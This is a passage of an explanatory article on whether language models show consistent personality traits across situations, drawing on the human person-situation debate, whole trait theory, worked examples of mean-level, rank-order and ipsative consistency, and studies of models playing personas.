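# Cross-situational consistency of traits in language models

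## Traits, states and situations

Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which an individual's behaviour keeps the same character when the setting changes. Psychologists have measured it in people since the 1920s and have argued about the results for nearly as long. It is now also discussed for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people describe these models as they would describe a person, calling one friendly and another blunt.

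Suppose a shop uses one model for two jobs, and someone asks whether the model is warm. On the shop's website, it chats with customers, asks after their dogs and apologises at length for late parcels. In the purchasing department, it haggles with suppliers by email in short, cool messages, naming a price and turning down the counter-offer without giving a reason.

A language model that is cheerful in a chat message but curt when haggling by email may have no lasting trait behind its cheerfulness, and its behaviour may simply be inconsistent. It may instead be adapting to the situation, as a kind-hearted buyer does when she stops joking and starts to bargain. The difference may also be noise, because language models often give different replies to the same request, and either reply could have turned up in either job. Telling these explanations apart takes many replies from each job, as well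 as replies from other models doing the same two jobs. If every model turns cool when it haggles, we learn something about haggling and very little about this model.

A trait is a tendency in behaviour that recurs across occasions and distinguishes one individual from another. If every model is polite in every reply, politeness does not meet this definition, because it does not distinguish one model from another. *Consistency Within and Across Situations* defines traits more broadly, to include interests, preferences and perceptions as well as behaviour, but with a language model it is safer to start from behaviour, which anyone can read. A state is the strength with which a trait shows on one occasion, for example the warmth of one reply. A situation is the setting of that occasion: the task, the conversation partner, the goal and the preceding text. In the shop, warmth is the candidate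 trait, each message has its own state of warmth, and customer chat and haggling are two situations. Jayawickreme, Fleeson and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Dynamics*, describe a trait as the whole distribution of a person's states, which makes variation part of the trait.

English has 17,953 words for traits, according to the psychologist David Funder in W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*. Researchers have reduced such vocabularies to a few broad dimensions, usually the Big Five: openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Warmth is mostly treated as part of agreeableness, though in some questionnaires it is part of extraversion.

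Psychologists have long used the word "trait" in two senses, as Krahé (1990) explains in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*. Some use it as a summary label for a pattern they have already observed, which does not explain the pattern. Others mean a disposition inside the person that causes the pattern. The definition above is a summary label, so it leaves open what, if anything, inside a model produces the pattern. Krahé also points out that the summary view can mislead, because an individual needs the opportunity to show a trait. For example, a person with no money has little chance to be generous. Similarly, a model used mainly to convert spreadsheets has hardly any chance to be warm, so its flat replies are poor evidence of coldness.

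### The person-situation debate

In a 1928 study, Hartshorne and May tested whether honesty is a trait. They gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren the chance to cheat, steal and lie without the children noticing the test. They used several tests for each kind of dishonesty, so a child might have the chance to steal money at a party, during play or in a classroom. They then computed how closely the tests agreed.

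They used the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1. At +1, children who cheat more also steal more, and one can be predicted exactly from the other. At 0, knowing how much a child cheats doesn't help predict how much the child steals. Krahé reports average correlations between the tests of −.003 to .312. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so even the highest leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained. Hartshorne and May concluded that children have no general disposition towards dishonesty, and that anyone predicting whether a child will resist a temptation should look at the temptation.

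Gordon Allport, one of the founders of personality psychology, raised objections to Hartshorne and May's study in 1937 that apply to language models with little change. He doubted that lying and stealing were the same thing to the children. A child may lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal, because she gets plenty of pocket money. The researchers had classed both acts as "dishonesty", and a low correlation might only mean that the children did not group them that way. Allport also complained that the correlations described the whole group. They showed that the children did not all vary in the same way from test to test, but each child could still have followed a consistent pattern. Somebody who scores a model's small talk and its refusals of dangerous requests on one scale of "agreeableness" may likewise be grouping behaviors that are unrelated in the model.

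The debate became general in 1968, when Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, a review of the evidence. He concluded that, with the possible exception of intelligence, "highly generalized behavior consistencies have not been demonstrated". According to Funder's chapter for W. W. Norton, the claim is that correlations between personality and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, seldom exceed .30, or .40 at most. The figure people remember is .30. The first correlation measures how well a personality test predicts behaviour, while the second compares behaviour across situations without a questionnaire. A language model could do badly on one and well on the other, so the two should be considered separately.

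The low correlations between traits and behavior do not show that situations explain the rest, though many psychologists concluded that they did. The variation a trait score leaves unexplained may come from the situation, but it may also come from chance or from the particular way one person responds to one situation. To measure situational effects, Funder and his colleague Daniel Ozer took famous experiments on attitude change, helping and obedience, including Stanley Milgram's, and converted the results into correlations. The correlation was −.39 between being in a hurry and helping a stranger, −.38 between the number of bystanders and helping, and .42 between the victim's isolation and obedience. These effects were about as large as Mischel's ceiling for the effect of traits. A later review of social psychology as a whole put the typical situational effect at only .21.

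Funder argues for the trait side. His comparison shows that a correlation of .40 is respectable by the standards of psychology, but not that it is high enough to act on. On that question, he argues that a correlation of .40 gives correct predictions about 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The 70% figure comes from a simplified display that sorts everybody into two equal halves, high and low. If scores follow a bell curve, as they more often do, the same correlation puts a person on the correct side of the middle about 63% of the time, which is only modestly better than guessing.

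Krahé suspects that the debate lasted so long partly because each camp used its own favourite method to refute the other. Situationists, who attributed behaviour mostly to the situation, ran experiments. They assigned people to conditions at random so that individual differences cancelled out, and counted a manipulation as successful when behaviour changed. Trait researchers mostly correlated questionnaires. The same problem can easily arise with language models, since a researcher who rewrites a prompt until the replies change is guaranteed to find change.

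Seymour Epstein's 1979 reply criticized the unit of measurement. Nearly everyone had been correlating single acts, and a single act is a poor measurement. For example, a child may leave the money alone one day because a teacher coughed. Epstein therefore averaged each person's responses over a growing number of occasions and examined how stable the averages were. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, he showed in several response domains that reliability increases with the number of occasions, and J. J. Jaccard had already found in 1974 that such aggregates are much easier to predict. Funder compares averaging to measuring a distance with metre sticks laid end to end. His classmates sometimes left gaps and sometimes overlapped the sticks, but over many placements the errors largely cancelled out.

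By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, if single acts correlate at .30 with one another, averages over ten acts correlate at about .81. So the same people can show both Mischel's .30 and a strong general tendency. Most people use trait words to describe the general tendency. Someone who calls a flatmate tidy is describing how the flatmate usually behaves, and may not be confident that the kitchen will be clean on a particular day.

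Epstein's averages over many days mainly show that behaviour is steady over time, which is different from being steady across situations. People see the same office and the same family from week to week, so a person's average may stay the same because the person is steady or because the situations are. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change the situations and measure again. In the abstract of a related paper, Epstein himself calls behaviour "often so highly situationally specific" that researchers who ignore this get results that fail to replicate. He concludes there that single acts tend to be too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad disposition, but he also warns that averaging the wrong things together loses information and can even lower reliability.

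Mischel came to care most about the information lost in averaging. He later wrote that researchers since Hartshorne and May had been wrong to expect personality to appear as a stable ranking of people on each dimension. He thought much of the variation was sensible. A funeral and a football match, for example, call for different behaviour, and Krahé notes that Mischel saw extreme consistency as a frequent sign that someone cannot cope with the demands of their surroundings. Later work, which *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* summarises, found that people also have stable patterns of the form "she does X when A but Y when B".

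### How a language model produces a reply

The core of a language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Given a piece of text, the program uses the weights to compute a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

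Language models are usually trained in at least two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict a very large body of text by many kinds of writers, so it picks up the manner of nurses and debt collectors alike. In the second, called instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds as an assistant would instead of merely continuing the text. Developers often add another round in which people or other models rate its answers. Much of what users take for a model's own personality probably comes from this later training.

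Everything else that shapes a reply arrives as input. The operator, here the shop, usually writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before the conversation and that customers normally do not see. It may assign a persona, a character or trait description for the model to adopt ("you are Max, a cheerful assistant"). The conversation so far follows the system prompt. All this input is called the context, and it includes nothing from yesterday's conversation unless some software saves notes and feeds them back in. Researchers can therefore write down the complete situation of a model that only exchanges text, which they have never been able to do for a child at a party.

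Chance enters where the program picks a token. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, governs how much. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose only two openings are in play for an email, "Sorry" with a score of 2 and "Noted" with a score of 1. At T = 1 the model opens with "Sorry" 73% of the time. At T = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at T = 2 it is 62%. As T approaches zero, the token with the highest score wins practically every time. One early token can set the tone of everything after it, since the program reads its own words back in as context. That is how one request can yield a warm email and a curt one. A very low temperature hides this spread without telling anyone how close the runner-up was, and a small change in the wording of the request may be enough to flip the result.

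In the old debate about human traits, Hartshorne and May could not know whether a child who stole at the party but not in the classroom was responding to the party or might have done the opposite a week later. With a language model, a researcher can run the identical situation a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier runs, and measure how much the replies vary when nothing has changed. Only variation beyond that amount needs to be explained by differences between situations.

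Identifying the individual is harder. The shop's two jobs use the same weights but almost certainly have different system prompts, and if the purchasing department wrote "be brief and firm" in its prompt, the department caused the coolness. One can treat the weights as the individual and the prompt as part of the situation, or treat the weights and prompt together as the individual, much as customers do when they get to know "Max". Either choice can be reasonable, but a claim about consistency means little until someone has chosen between them.

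### A few test situations, many uses

This matters in practice because testers try a model in a handful of situations, and users then bring thousands of others. Suppose the shop had chosen its model with a fifty-item personality questionnaire. All fifty answers would arguably come from one situation, filling in a form. Adding another fifty items would make the score steadier, for Epstein's reason, but would provide no new evidence about how the model behaves with angry customers, in long conversations, or with a supplier whose emails also come from a language model.

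The same is true of the model's average in use. It may look stable for months because the mix of requests stays the same, then shift within a week when the shop gives the model a new job, even though the weights haven't changed. A shop choosing between two models also needs to know whether the one that scores as warmer on a test will be warmer with its customers. If test and use correlate at Mischel's .30 and the scores follow a bell curve, the model with the higher test score will be the warmer one in use about 60% of the time.

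## A trait as a distribution of states

An average warmth score of 5 out of 7 may describe a model that consistently writes moderately warm replies, or one that is effusive with customers and cold with suppliers. Whole trait theory, a theory of human personality, treats both the average and the spread as parts of the trait. The psychologist William Fleeson laid the groundwork for it in 2001, and Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole trait theory*, added an account of causes.

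In whole trait theory, a trait has two parts. The descriptive part is the distribution of a person's states, including its mean, width and shape. The explanatory part is the social-cognitive mechanisms that produce those states, such as goals, beliefs and appraisals (readings of what a situation means for oneself). Checking the descriptive part in a language model requires many replies, and checking the explanatory part also requires evidence about how the model arrives at them.

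### How widely one person varies

In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (2001), Fleeson reported three studies that followed people through two to three weeks of everyday life. He used experience sampling, in which participants repeatedly describe their own behaviour during the day. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), he explains that participants might carry a handheld device and, several times a day, rate from 1 to 7 how well each of five traits fits what they are doing. The traits were the Big Five, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism and intellect in place of openness. After a few weeks, each participant has a tally for each trait showing how often he or she acted at each level.

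Two women can both average 4 on extraversion. If one rates herself 4 nearly every time, "moderately extraverted" describes her well. If the other rates herself 1 in seminars and 7 at parties, the label fits hardly any moment of her week. Fleeson found that most people are closer to the second woman, with the typical participant regularly showing nearly every level of every trait.

To judge whether this within-person variation in behaviour was large, Fleeson compared it with two other quantities. The first was variation in emotion, which most people think of as changeable, and behaviour varied just as much. The second was variation between people. A typical participant's states varied more over the day than participants' averages varied from person to person, as measured by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average).

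Yet the averages hardly moved. When Fleeson split each person's reports by week, the averages from the two weeks correlated at about .9, which he ranks among the highest correlations in psychology. The formula that reconciles Mischel's .30 with Epstein's stable averages applies here too. If two single reports correlate at r, averages over k reports correlate at

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Suppose people report five times a day, or 35 times a week, and single reports correlate at only .20. The weekly averages then correlate at .90. (The formula assumes that all pairs of reports are equally similar, but two reports from the same party are probably more alike than most.) Fleeson concluded that the situationists were right about moments and the trait researchers about averages. But two ordinary weeks contain much the same situations, so the .90 has the same weakness as Epstein's averages over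 days, and it doesn't show that the liveliest guest at a party will also be the liveliest person in a seminar.

The width of the distribution was also stable, in that people who varied a lot in one half of the data tended to vary a lot in the other. The same held for skew (how far the distribution leans to one side) and kurtosis (roughly, how much of it lies in the extremes). This is the most original result in the studies, because it means that people differ from one another in how much they vary. But I would rely on it less than on the averages, because people with a skewed distribution on one trait tended to have one on other traits as well. That could reflect personality or a habit of using the rating scale in a certain way, and we can't tell which from self-ratings alone.

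Fleeson also tested whether the variation was more than noise. He found that the time of day and the number of other people present both helped to predict how extraverted someone was acting. People differed in how strongly they reacted to these cues, and this accounted for part of the width of their distributions. He extended this work in 2007, finding that people's states depend on features of their situation.

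The balance between the two kinds of variation differs from study to study. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, a recent study of people in everyday settings, reports intraclass correlations (the share of variance that lies between individuals) ranging from .48 for extraversion to .58 for agreeableness. Its participants differed from each other about as much as each person varied across occasions. Fleeson's comparison implies a between-person share below one half. Both results leave plenty of variation within a person, but neither should be used as the normal human value when assessing language models.

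### What produces the states

A shy teacher may talk loudly all morning because she wants her class to understand fractions. In whole trait theory, her goal and her interpretation of the classroom explain these extraverted states, which are as much a part of her trait as her quiet evenings are. Jayawickreme and colleagues also describe how such states could change a person over time. If acting extraverted wins her friends, the reward strengthens the behaviour, and many such small episodes may eventually shift her whole distribution of states.

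Without the explanatory part, a trait easily becomes a circular explanation. Someone observes that the teacher is talkative, calls her extraverted, and then cites her extraversion to explain why she talks. Boag (2018), in *Personality Dynamics, Motivation, and the Logic of Explanation*, raises this problem along with reification, the mistake of treating a summary as a thing that can act. He thinks theories built on processes avoid many of these difficulties but still lack a satisfactory account of motivation. Circular explanations are especially tempting for language models. "It apologised because it is agreeable" sounds like an explanation but usually adds no information beyond the fact that the model apologised.

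Whole trait theory does not obviously rule out a computer program having the explanatory part of a trait. Ratchford and Jayawickreme (2025), in *Connecting theories of personality dynamics and mental computational processes*, count mental computations among the mechanisms that drive a person's states. Jayawickreme and colleagues also cite work from 2010 in which Stephen Read's team built neural networks that reproduced the structure of the Big Five and the way states change with the situation. Read's team built systems for approaching rewards and avoiding threats into those networks. A language model, by contrast, starts out as a predictor of text, and research on its internal workings would need to determine whether training gives it anything that functions as a goal. The gradual strengthening through reward is harder to apply to language models because ordinary use doesn't change their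 weights, so something similar could happen only in training.

### Which individual?

The descriptive part seems easier to apply to language models, but it requires specifying the individual whose states make up the distribution. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality (2025)* divides the research into work on a model's internal personality and work on personality induced by a prompt. Both kinds of study report the "personality of a language model", but they often describe different individuals.

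If we treat a model's weights as the individual, the system prompt is part of the situation. Suppose a shop uses one model to chat with customers and to email suppliers, and it is cheerful in the chats and curt in the emails. Both then come from one individual with a wide distribution of warmth. If other models also turn curt under the purchasing prompt, and the shop's model is the warmest of them in both jobs, its warmth varies a great deal but its rank among the models stays the same.

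If the individual is instead the weights together with the system prompt, the shop uses two individuals. The difference between the chats and the emails is then a difference between two individuals, so it isn't an inconsistency. The customer-service assistant would be inconsistent if, for instance, it were kind to people asking about parcels and brusque with people asking for refunds. This definition is the natural choice for anyone responsible for one finished product, since customers never use the weights without the prompt.

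The persona can also be treated as the individual. Suppose the shop calls its assistant Max, describes him in a paragraph, and later moves that paragraph to a model from another company. If Max turns sarcastic on the day of the move, his customers will say that he has changed, and on this definition they are right, even though neither model's manner has changed. Researchers study this kind of individual when they assign a persona and check whether it holds up across settings, as Han, Kwon and Gratch do with the help of whole trait theory.

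The same thousand replies can thus show one inconsistent individual or two consistent ones, depending on how we define the individual. A buyer comparing two models before writing any prompts should probably treat the weights as the individual, because the buyer is paying for the weights. Changing the definition partway through an argument causes problems, and this has happened in the literature.

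### Occasions, states and reruns

Psychologists have not agreed on how long an occasion lasts. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* lists studies in which a "state" covered the current moment, the last few hours, the past day, or the past week. For a language model, an occasion could be a single reply, a whole conversation, or a long task in which the model works as an agent. A single reply is the most convenient unit, but thirty replies from one conversation are not independent occasions, because an unfriendly opening may make all the later replies less friendly. Thirty separate conversations give much better evidence, though they cannot show how a long conversation changes a model's manner.

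The definition of a state needs some narrowing for language models. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* quotes Fleeson and Jayawickreme's definition, in which a state has the same emotional, behavioural and cognitive content as the trait but lasts for less time. Only the behaviour is visible in a model's reply. "I'm so sorry about your parcel" is a warm sentence whether or not any feeling or thought lies behind it. The state can therefore be a rating of the text, made by people or by a second model with a scoring guide. Fleeson's participants rated themselves, but a model asked how warm it has just been will only produce more text, which somebody has to check against the reply.

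In *It's About Time*, Wilt and Revelle warn that psychologists must separate meaningful change from random variation. With a language model, researchers can measure the random variation by rerunning an identical input, then calculate how much of the variation across situations exceeds it.

For one model, the variance of the states (the square of their standard deviation) splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the situation averages + average variance among reruns.

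Suppose the shop runs a typical customer message and a typical supplier email 100 times each and has the replies rated for warmth from 1 to 7. The customer replies average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the supplier replies average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. If both jobs are equally common, the difference between their averages contributes a variance of 2.25, about 78% of the total, and sampling noise across reruns contributes 0.625, or about 22%.

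The total standard deviation in this example is 1.7. If nine messages in ten come from customers, it drops to about 1.1 and the average rises from 4.5 to 5.7, even though the model and its reply to each message are unchanged. A person has some control over how often she goes to parties, but operators and users determine the mix of situations a model encounters. A state distribution therefore means little unless the tester reports that mix. The tester should also report the sampling temperature, because part of the spread that looks like personality comes from this setting, which an engineer can easily change.

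These facts make stability a weaker finding for a model than for a person. Fleeson needed data to show that people's averages hold from week to week. If a model's weights, temperature and mix of requests are fixed, and no conversation carries over into the next, two large random samples of its replies will have nearly the same mean and spread simply because they come from the same distribution. The descriptive part of whole trait theory therefore transfers to models easily, perhaps too easily, since even a loaded die has a stable distribution. It is harder to establish whether a model's distribution differs from those of other models, and whether anything about it carries over to situations outside the sample.

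### The case against model personality

Some researchers think the word "personality" should not be applied to language models. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) collected six characteristics that psychologists commonly require of personality traits: they are internal, are stable over time, are consistent across situations, capture differences between individuals, influence behaviour, and summarise it in suitable words. After reviewing research that gave Big Five questionnaires to language models, the researchers concluded that models do not fully meet any of the six.

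The evidence on internal factors is mixed. Some studies found that models answer related questions in related ways, while others found that the answers shift with the format of the test, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed inner disposition. Repeated tests have often given similar scores over time, but one close study found limited stability, and few studies have reported the correlation between a first and a second test. A model's stored weights do not change on their own. If a commercial chatbot scores differently on a later test, the difference may be due to chance, or the company may have changed the model or its hidden prompt, in which case the later test may have measured a different individual under the same name.

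Zierahn and colleagues question whether traits are consistent across situations, pointing out that scores change with the wording of the prompt, the conversation partner, and personality descriptions that researchers put in the prompt. The last of these counts as inconsistency only if the individual is the weights alone. If the individual is the weights plus the prompt, a model that acts grumpy after being asked to is not being inconsistent. When they discuss behavioural relevance, however, they accept prompted personalities as evidence in favour, because models with such prompts write different posts and take different risks. This treats the persona as the individual. Using one definition throughout would weaken one of the two arguments. Sensitivity to small changes in wording remains a serious objection under either definition, though some of it may reflect response bias in questionnaires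 more than any change in how a model treats people.

The remaining characteristics are that individuals differ and that the description suits them. The reviewed models mostly described themselves in the same flattering way, as open, conscientious, agreeable and calm. Many questionnaire items, such as "I leave my belongings around", are absurd when addressed to a program.

In July 2026 the same team followed up with measurements in *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026). They assessed five Big Five questionnaires for content validity, meaning how well the items fit and cover what they should measure, and gave the best one to 244 models from 49 families. The original human items failed the assessment, but items rewritten for language models could pass it. This verdict is milder than the one in March, when the team said human trait words were useful for models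 "neither in theory nor in practice". *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from tests of sexism, racism and morality that researchers should not apply human tests to models without adapting them first.

Even with better items, the questionnaire told the models apart very poorly, as differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance. Scores on four of the five dimensions correlated at .92 or higher, so a model's score on one nearly determined its scores on the other three. In people, the five dimensions are separate enough that a kind person may well be disorganised. Instruction tuning also shifted scores towards socially desirable answers, according to a comparison of base models, which have only learned to predict text, with tuned versions of the same models. I suspect the four correlated dimensions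 largely measure the size of this shift, although the correlations alone do not prove it.

This is strong evidence against reading a model's Big Five profile as one would read a person's, but weaker evidence that models behave alike. All 244 models were answering a questionnaire, and tuning strongly encourages models to give socially desirable answers. Two models that both endorse "I am considerate" could still treat an angry customer quite differently. The sample also included about five models per family, and models from the same family may resemble each other more than a broader selection would.

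### A more modest trait

If a trait is defined purely by behaviour, several of the six requirements no longer apply. Researchers do not need to show an inner cause or a match with the Big Five. They still need to show differences between individuals, because these are part of the definition, and they still need to test more than one situation, at least if they want to use the trait to predict behaviour. A claim such as "with its default prompt, this model writes warmer replies than most others across these twenty kinds of request" can be measured and could turn out to be false.

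A trait in this modest sense also lacks much of what makes human traits useful. Fleeson lists happiness, career success, marital satisfaction and longevity among the things that people's traits predict. Psychologists established those links one at a time in people, and they can't be assumed to hold for a model's warmth score. Without separate evidence from models for each link, a high warmth score does not justify even a guess that a model will be trusting or reluctant to deliver bad news.

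In their March paper, Zierahn and colleagues suggest that models may have stable characteristics of their own, such as how strictly a model follows instructions, its style, how it aligns itself with a conversation partner, and its ability to adapt. The last two would change how we interpret a wide distribution. If a model always matches its user's tone, its warmth will vary widely between users, but its tendency to match will hardly vary. Fleeson asked whether a highly variable person is flexible or merely incoherent, and left the question open. For a model, a tester can begin to answer it by sending the same friendly message a hundred times and the same rude one a hundred times. If the replies differ between the two messages but barely differ among repeats of the same message, the variation is a response to the user.

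## Three senses of consistency

Once a tester has rerun every request often enough to average out the noise, each model has one warmth score per situation. Someone who calls these scores consistent may mean that the level of warmth stays the same across situations, that the models keep the same order of warmth, or that each model keeps the same order among its own traits. Psychologists call these mean-level, rank-order and ipsative consistency. Scores can be consistent in one sense but not the others, so two people can look at the same scores and disagree about whether a model is consistent.

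Mean-level consistency is about the average. For one trait, let M_s be the mean score of all individuals in situation s and M_t their mean in situation t. The trait is perfectly consistent in this sense if the two means are equal. No correlation comes into it. Psychologists usually express the gap as Cohen's d,

d = (M_s − M_t) / SD,

where SD is the standard deviation among individuals, pooled over the two situations. A d of 0.5 means that the average has moved by half the typical distance between an individual and the mean.

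Rank-order consistency is a correlation across individuals. Take one trait, list everyone's score in the first situation and again in the second, and correlate the two lists. If x_i and y_i are individual i's two scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the means,

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²].

This is Pearson's correlation. Since the formula uses only distances from the mean, adding three points to everyone's score in one situation doesn't change the correlation. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. Psychologists call both "rank-order", though only Spearman's uses ranks.

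Ipsative consistency uses the same formula but sums over the traits of a single individual. The two lists might be one model's scores for warmth, curiosity and orderliness in small talk and its scores for the same traits in a negotiation. Unlike a rank-order correlation, which requires several individuals but only one trait, this can be calculated for one individual if several traits are measured on a common scale.

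### An invented example

The following warmth scores, from 0 to 10, are invented.

| Warmth (invented) | Small talk | Tutoring | Negotiation | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Model C | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The mean falls from 6 in small talk to 4 in negotiation, a d of about 0.76. The rank-order correlation between these two situations uses the distances from each situation's mean. In small talk, A, B and C are at +1, −3 and +2. In negotiation, they are at −3, +1 and +2. The products are −3, −3 and +4, which add up to −2, and the squares add up to 14 in each situation. The correlation is therefore −2/14, or −0.14.

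That looks like no consistency at all, yet model C is the warmest in both situations. Only A and B trade places, and Spearman's correlation is 0.50. A buyer who simply wants the warmest negotiator could have picked it from the small-talk scores, while a buyer choosing between A and B would have picked the wrong one. (Three models are far too few for a real study, of course. One changed score would move these figures a great deal.)

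Tutoring and code review correlate at 1.00, since every model has the same score in both. Four other pairs correlate at 0.65 each, and the average over all six pairs is 0.58. A paper that reported only this average would describe none of the pairs well and would hide the low correlation between small talk and negotiation.

To see ipsative consistency, give model A two more traits.

| Model A (invented) | Small talk | Tutoring | Negotiation | Code review |
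|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Curiosity | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Orderliness | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Between small talk and negotiation, model A loses six points on every trait and drops from second place to last among the models in warmth. Its ipsative correlation is still 1.00, because curiosity remains its highest trait, followed by warmth and then orderliness. Between tutoring and code review, no model's warmth changes, so warmth is perfectly consistent in both the mean-level and the rank-order sense. But A's curiosity and orderliness swap places, and its ipsative correlation is −0.93.

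The other combinations are easy to construct. If every model lost three points of warmth in negotiation, the mean would fall but the models' order would stay the same. If half the models became warmer and the other half colder by the same amount, the mean would stay the same but the order might reverse.

### Borrowing the measures from research on people

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, applied all three measures to models. They used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 40 items. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it important to live in secure surroundings, and the respondent rates how similar that person is to them. The answers yield scores on the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, tradition, achievement and power. Before or around each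 item, the researchers placed text that should be irrelevant to values, such as a short chat about chess, a Wikipedia paragraph on a genre of music, or the syntax of a programming language.

In a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's order of values was nearly the same after a paragraph on heavy metal as after one on jazz, with a correlation of .92. But its order when the same questions were presented as C++ code correlated at only .05 with its order in ordinary chat, so either order was practically useless for predicting the other.

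The mean-level results need more caution. The largest shift in ChatGPT's scores had an absolute d of 5.86, while the largest in the human comparison studies, one of which followed people from age 20 to 28, was 0.53. However, the human d is the shift divided by the spread of scores among different people, which is wide. The researchers had no such group for ChatGPT, so they gave it the questionnaire 50 times with the answer options in different orders and divided by the spread among those runs. If that spread is small, even a modest shift gives a very large d. ChatGPT's shifts may well be large, but 5.86 and 0.53 can't be compared directly.

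The same problem can make an erratic model look steady. In a comparison of six models across five text formats, a small model called Zephyr had the second-smallest mean-level shifts (average d = 0.43) but the lowest rank-order and ipsative correlations (.11 and .13). Its answers probably depended so much on the order of the options that the large spread shrank every d. A different model came first on each of the three measures. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had the highest rank-order consistency (.50) but the second-lowest ipsative consistency (.24). "Rank-order" here referred to the order of text formats and of answer orderings within one model, so none of these figures measures whether one model is reliably more benevolent than another.

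### Gandalf after a game of chess

The main study, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), came a year later and tested 21 models from six families, including Llama 2, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-3.5. This time there was a proper population to rank, because each model played 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, from Gandalf to Sauron, and 50 real people, from Mother Teresa to Stalin.

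Each test began with a prompt that assigned the persona. A second copy of the same model played a human user and opened with a fixed line on one of five topics: a joke, a poem, a chess move, the Battle of Hastings or a sentence with bad grammar. After the two copies exchanged three messages, the user's next message was an item from the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers recorded the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. They asked each item separately after the same conversation, so no answer could influence the next. With five repetitions, the Tolkien characters alone required 60,000 questions per model.

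The researchers then subtracted each persona's average answer from its scores. This removes any tendency to agree with everything, but it also removes any rise or fall shared by all ten values, so the study provides little evidence about mean-level consistency. To measure rank-order consistency, they correlated the personas' scores on each value between every pair of topics, then averaged the correlations over pairs and values. They also gave the questionnaire to each model without a persona and computed ipsative consistency from the order of the model's ten values.

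Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral, scored highest on both measures. Its rank-order score was .43 for the Tolkien characters and .50 for the real people, and its ipsative score without a persona was .84. Qwen-72B's rank-order score was close for the real people, at .46, but only .24 for the Tolkien characters. The Llama 2 and Phi models generally scored much lower, although the largest Llama 2 chat model had an ipsative score of .47.

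For comparison, people's rank order on the ten values correlates at .57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and at .66 between 20 and 28. This comparison favors the models, because their values were measured after a few messages about chess, while people's were measured years apart. Kovač and colleagues therefore take a score below the human figure as a sign of poor stability, but don't take a matching score as evidence of human-like stability. All 21 models fell below the human figure on rank order. Mixtral's ipsative score of .84 is very weak evidence of human-like stability, even though it is above the human figures of .66 and .59.

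The rank-order figure (.43) measures how well differences between personas within one model hold across conversation topics, such as whether Gandalf remains more benevolent than Sauron. The ipsative figure (.84) measures how well the order of Mixtral's own values holds across topics when it has no persona, such as whether it still puts benevolence above power. Because they measure different things, the two figures don't show that Mixtral's own values are twice as consistent as those of its characters, and neither compares Mixtral with another model. Anyone who uses a model to simulate survey respondents needs the rank-order figure, while anyone who deploys it as a plain assistant may care more about the ipsative one.

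An ipsative correlation can also be high because all the characters have a similar order of values. Suppose all 60 consistently put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, and the small differences between them were mostly noise. The ipsative correlations would then be close to 1 and the rank-order correlations close to 0. A stricter test would first subtract the group's average profile from each individual's, leaving only what is distinctive. The study did not do this, so part of Mixtral's .84 may come from an order of values that many chatbots share.

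Something similar happened as conversations grew longer. When Mixtral played the Tolkien characters, rank-order consistency fell from .42 after three messages to about .17 after 35, then barely changed through message 43. Ipsative consistency stayed high throughout. The researchers suspected that the characters were becoming more alike, so they gave Mixtral the questionnaire with no persona or conversation and compared the result with the characters' profiles. The longer the conversation, the closer the profiles came to this neutral one. A tester who measured only ipsative consistency would have missed this. Because of its cost, the experiment covered only one model and one population, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about long conversations.

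Instruction tuning may contribute to this. Every tuned model had higher ipsative consistency than its base version, but the effect on rank order was unclear. Kovač and colleagues suggest that tuning pushes a model towards a single well-behaved profile, which helps when the model has no persona but interferes when it has to play a character such as Sauron.

The researchers also tried three tasks that were closer to behaviour. Each character decided how many coins to give a beggar and what to do with a lost bag of gold, and each real person decided how much time to set aside for religious practice. The best rank-order figures were .31 for giving, .16 for the bag and .68 for religion, so consistency depended heavily on the task. In a separate analysis, the correlation between a character's benevolence score on the questionnaire and its donations was below .3, even for Mixtral. This is about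 the same as Mischel's old ceiling for correlations between personality tests and behaviour, even though both the test and the behaviour here were multiple-choice questions.

### What newer models changed

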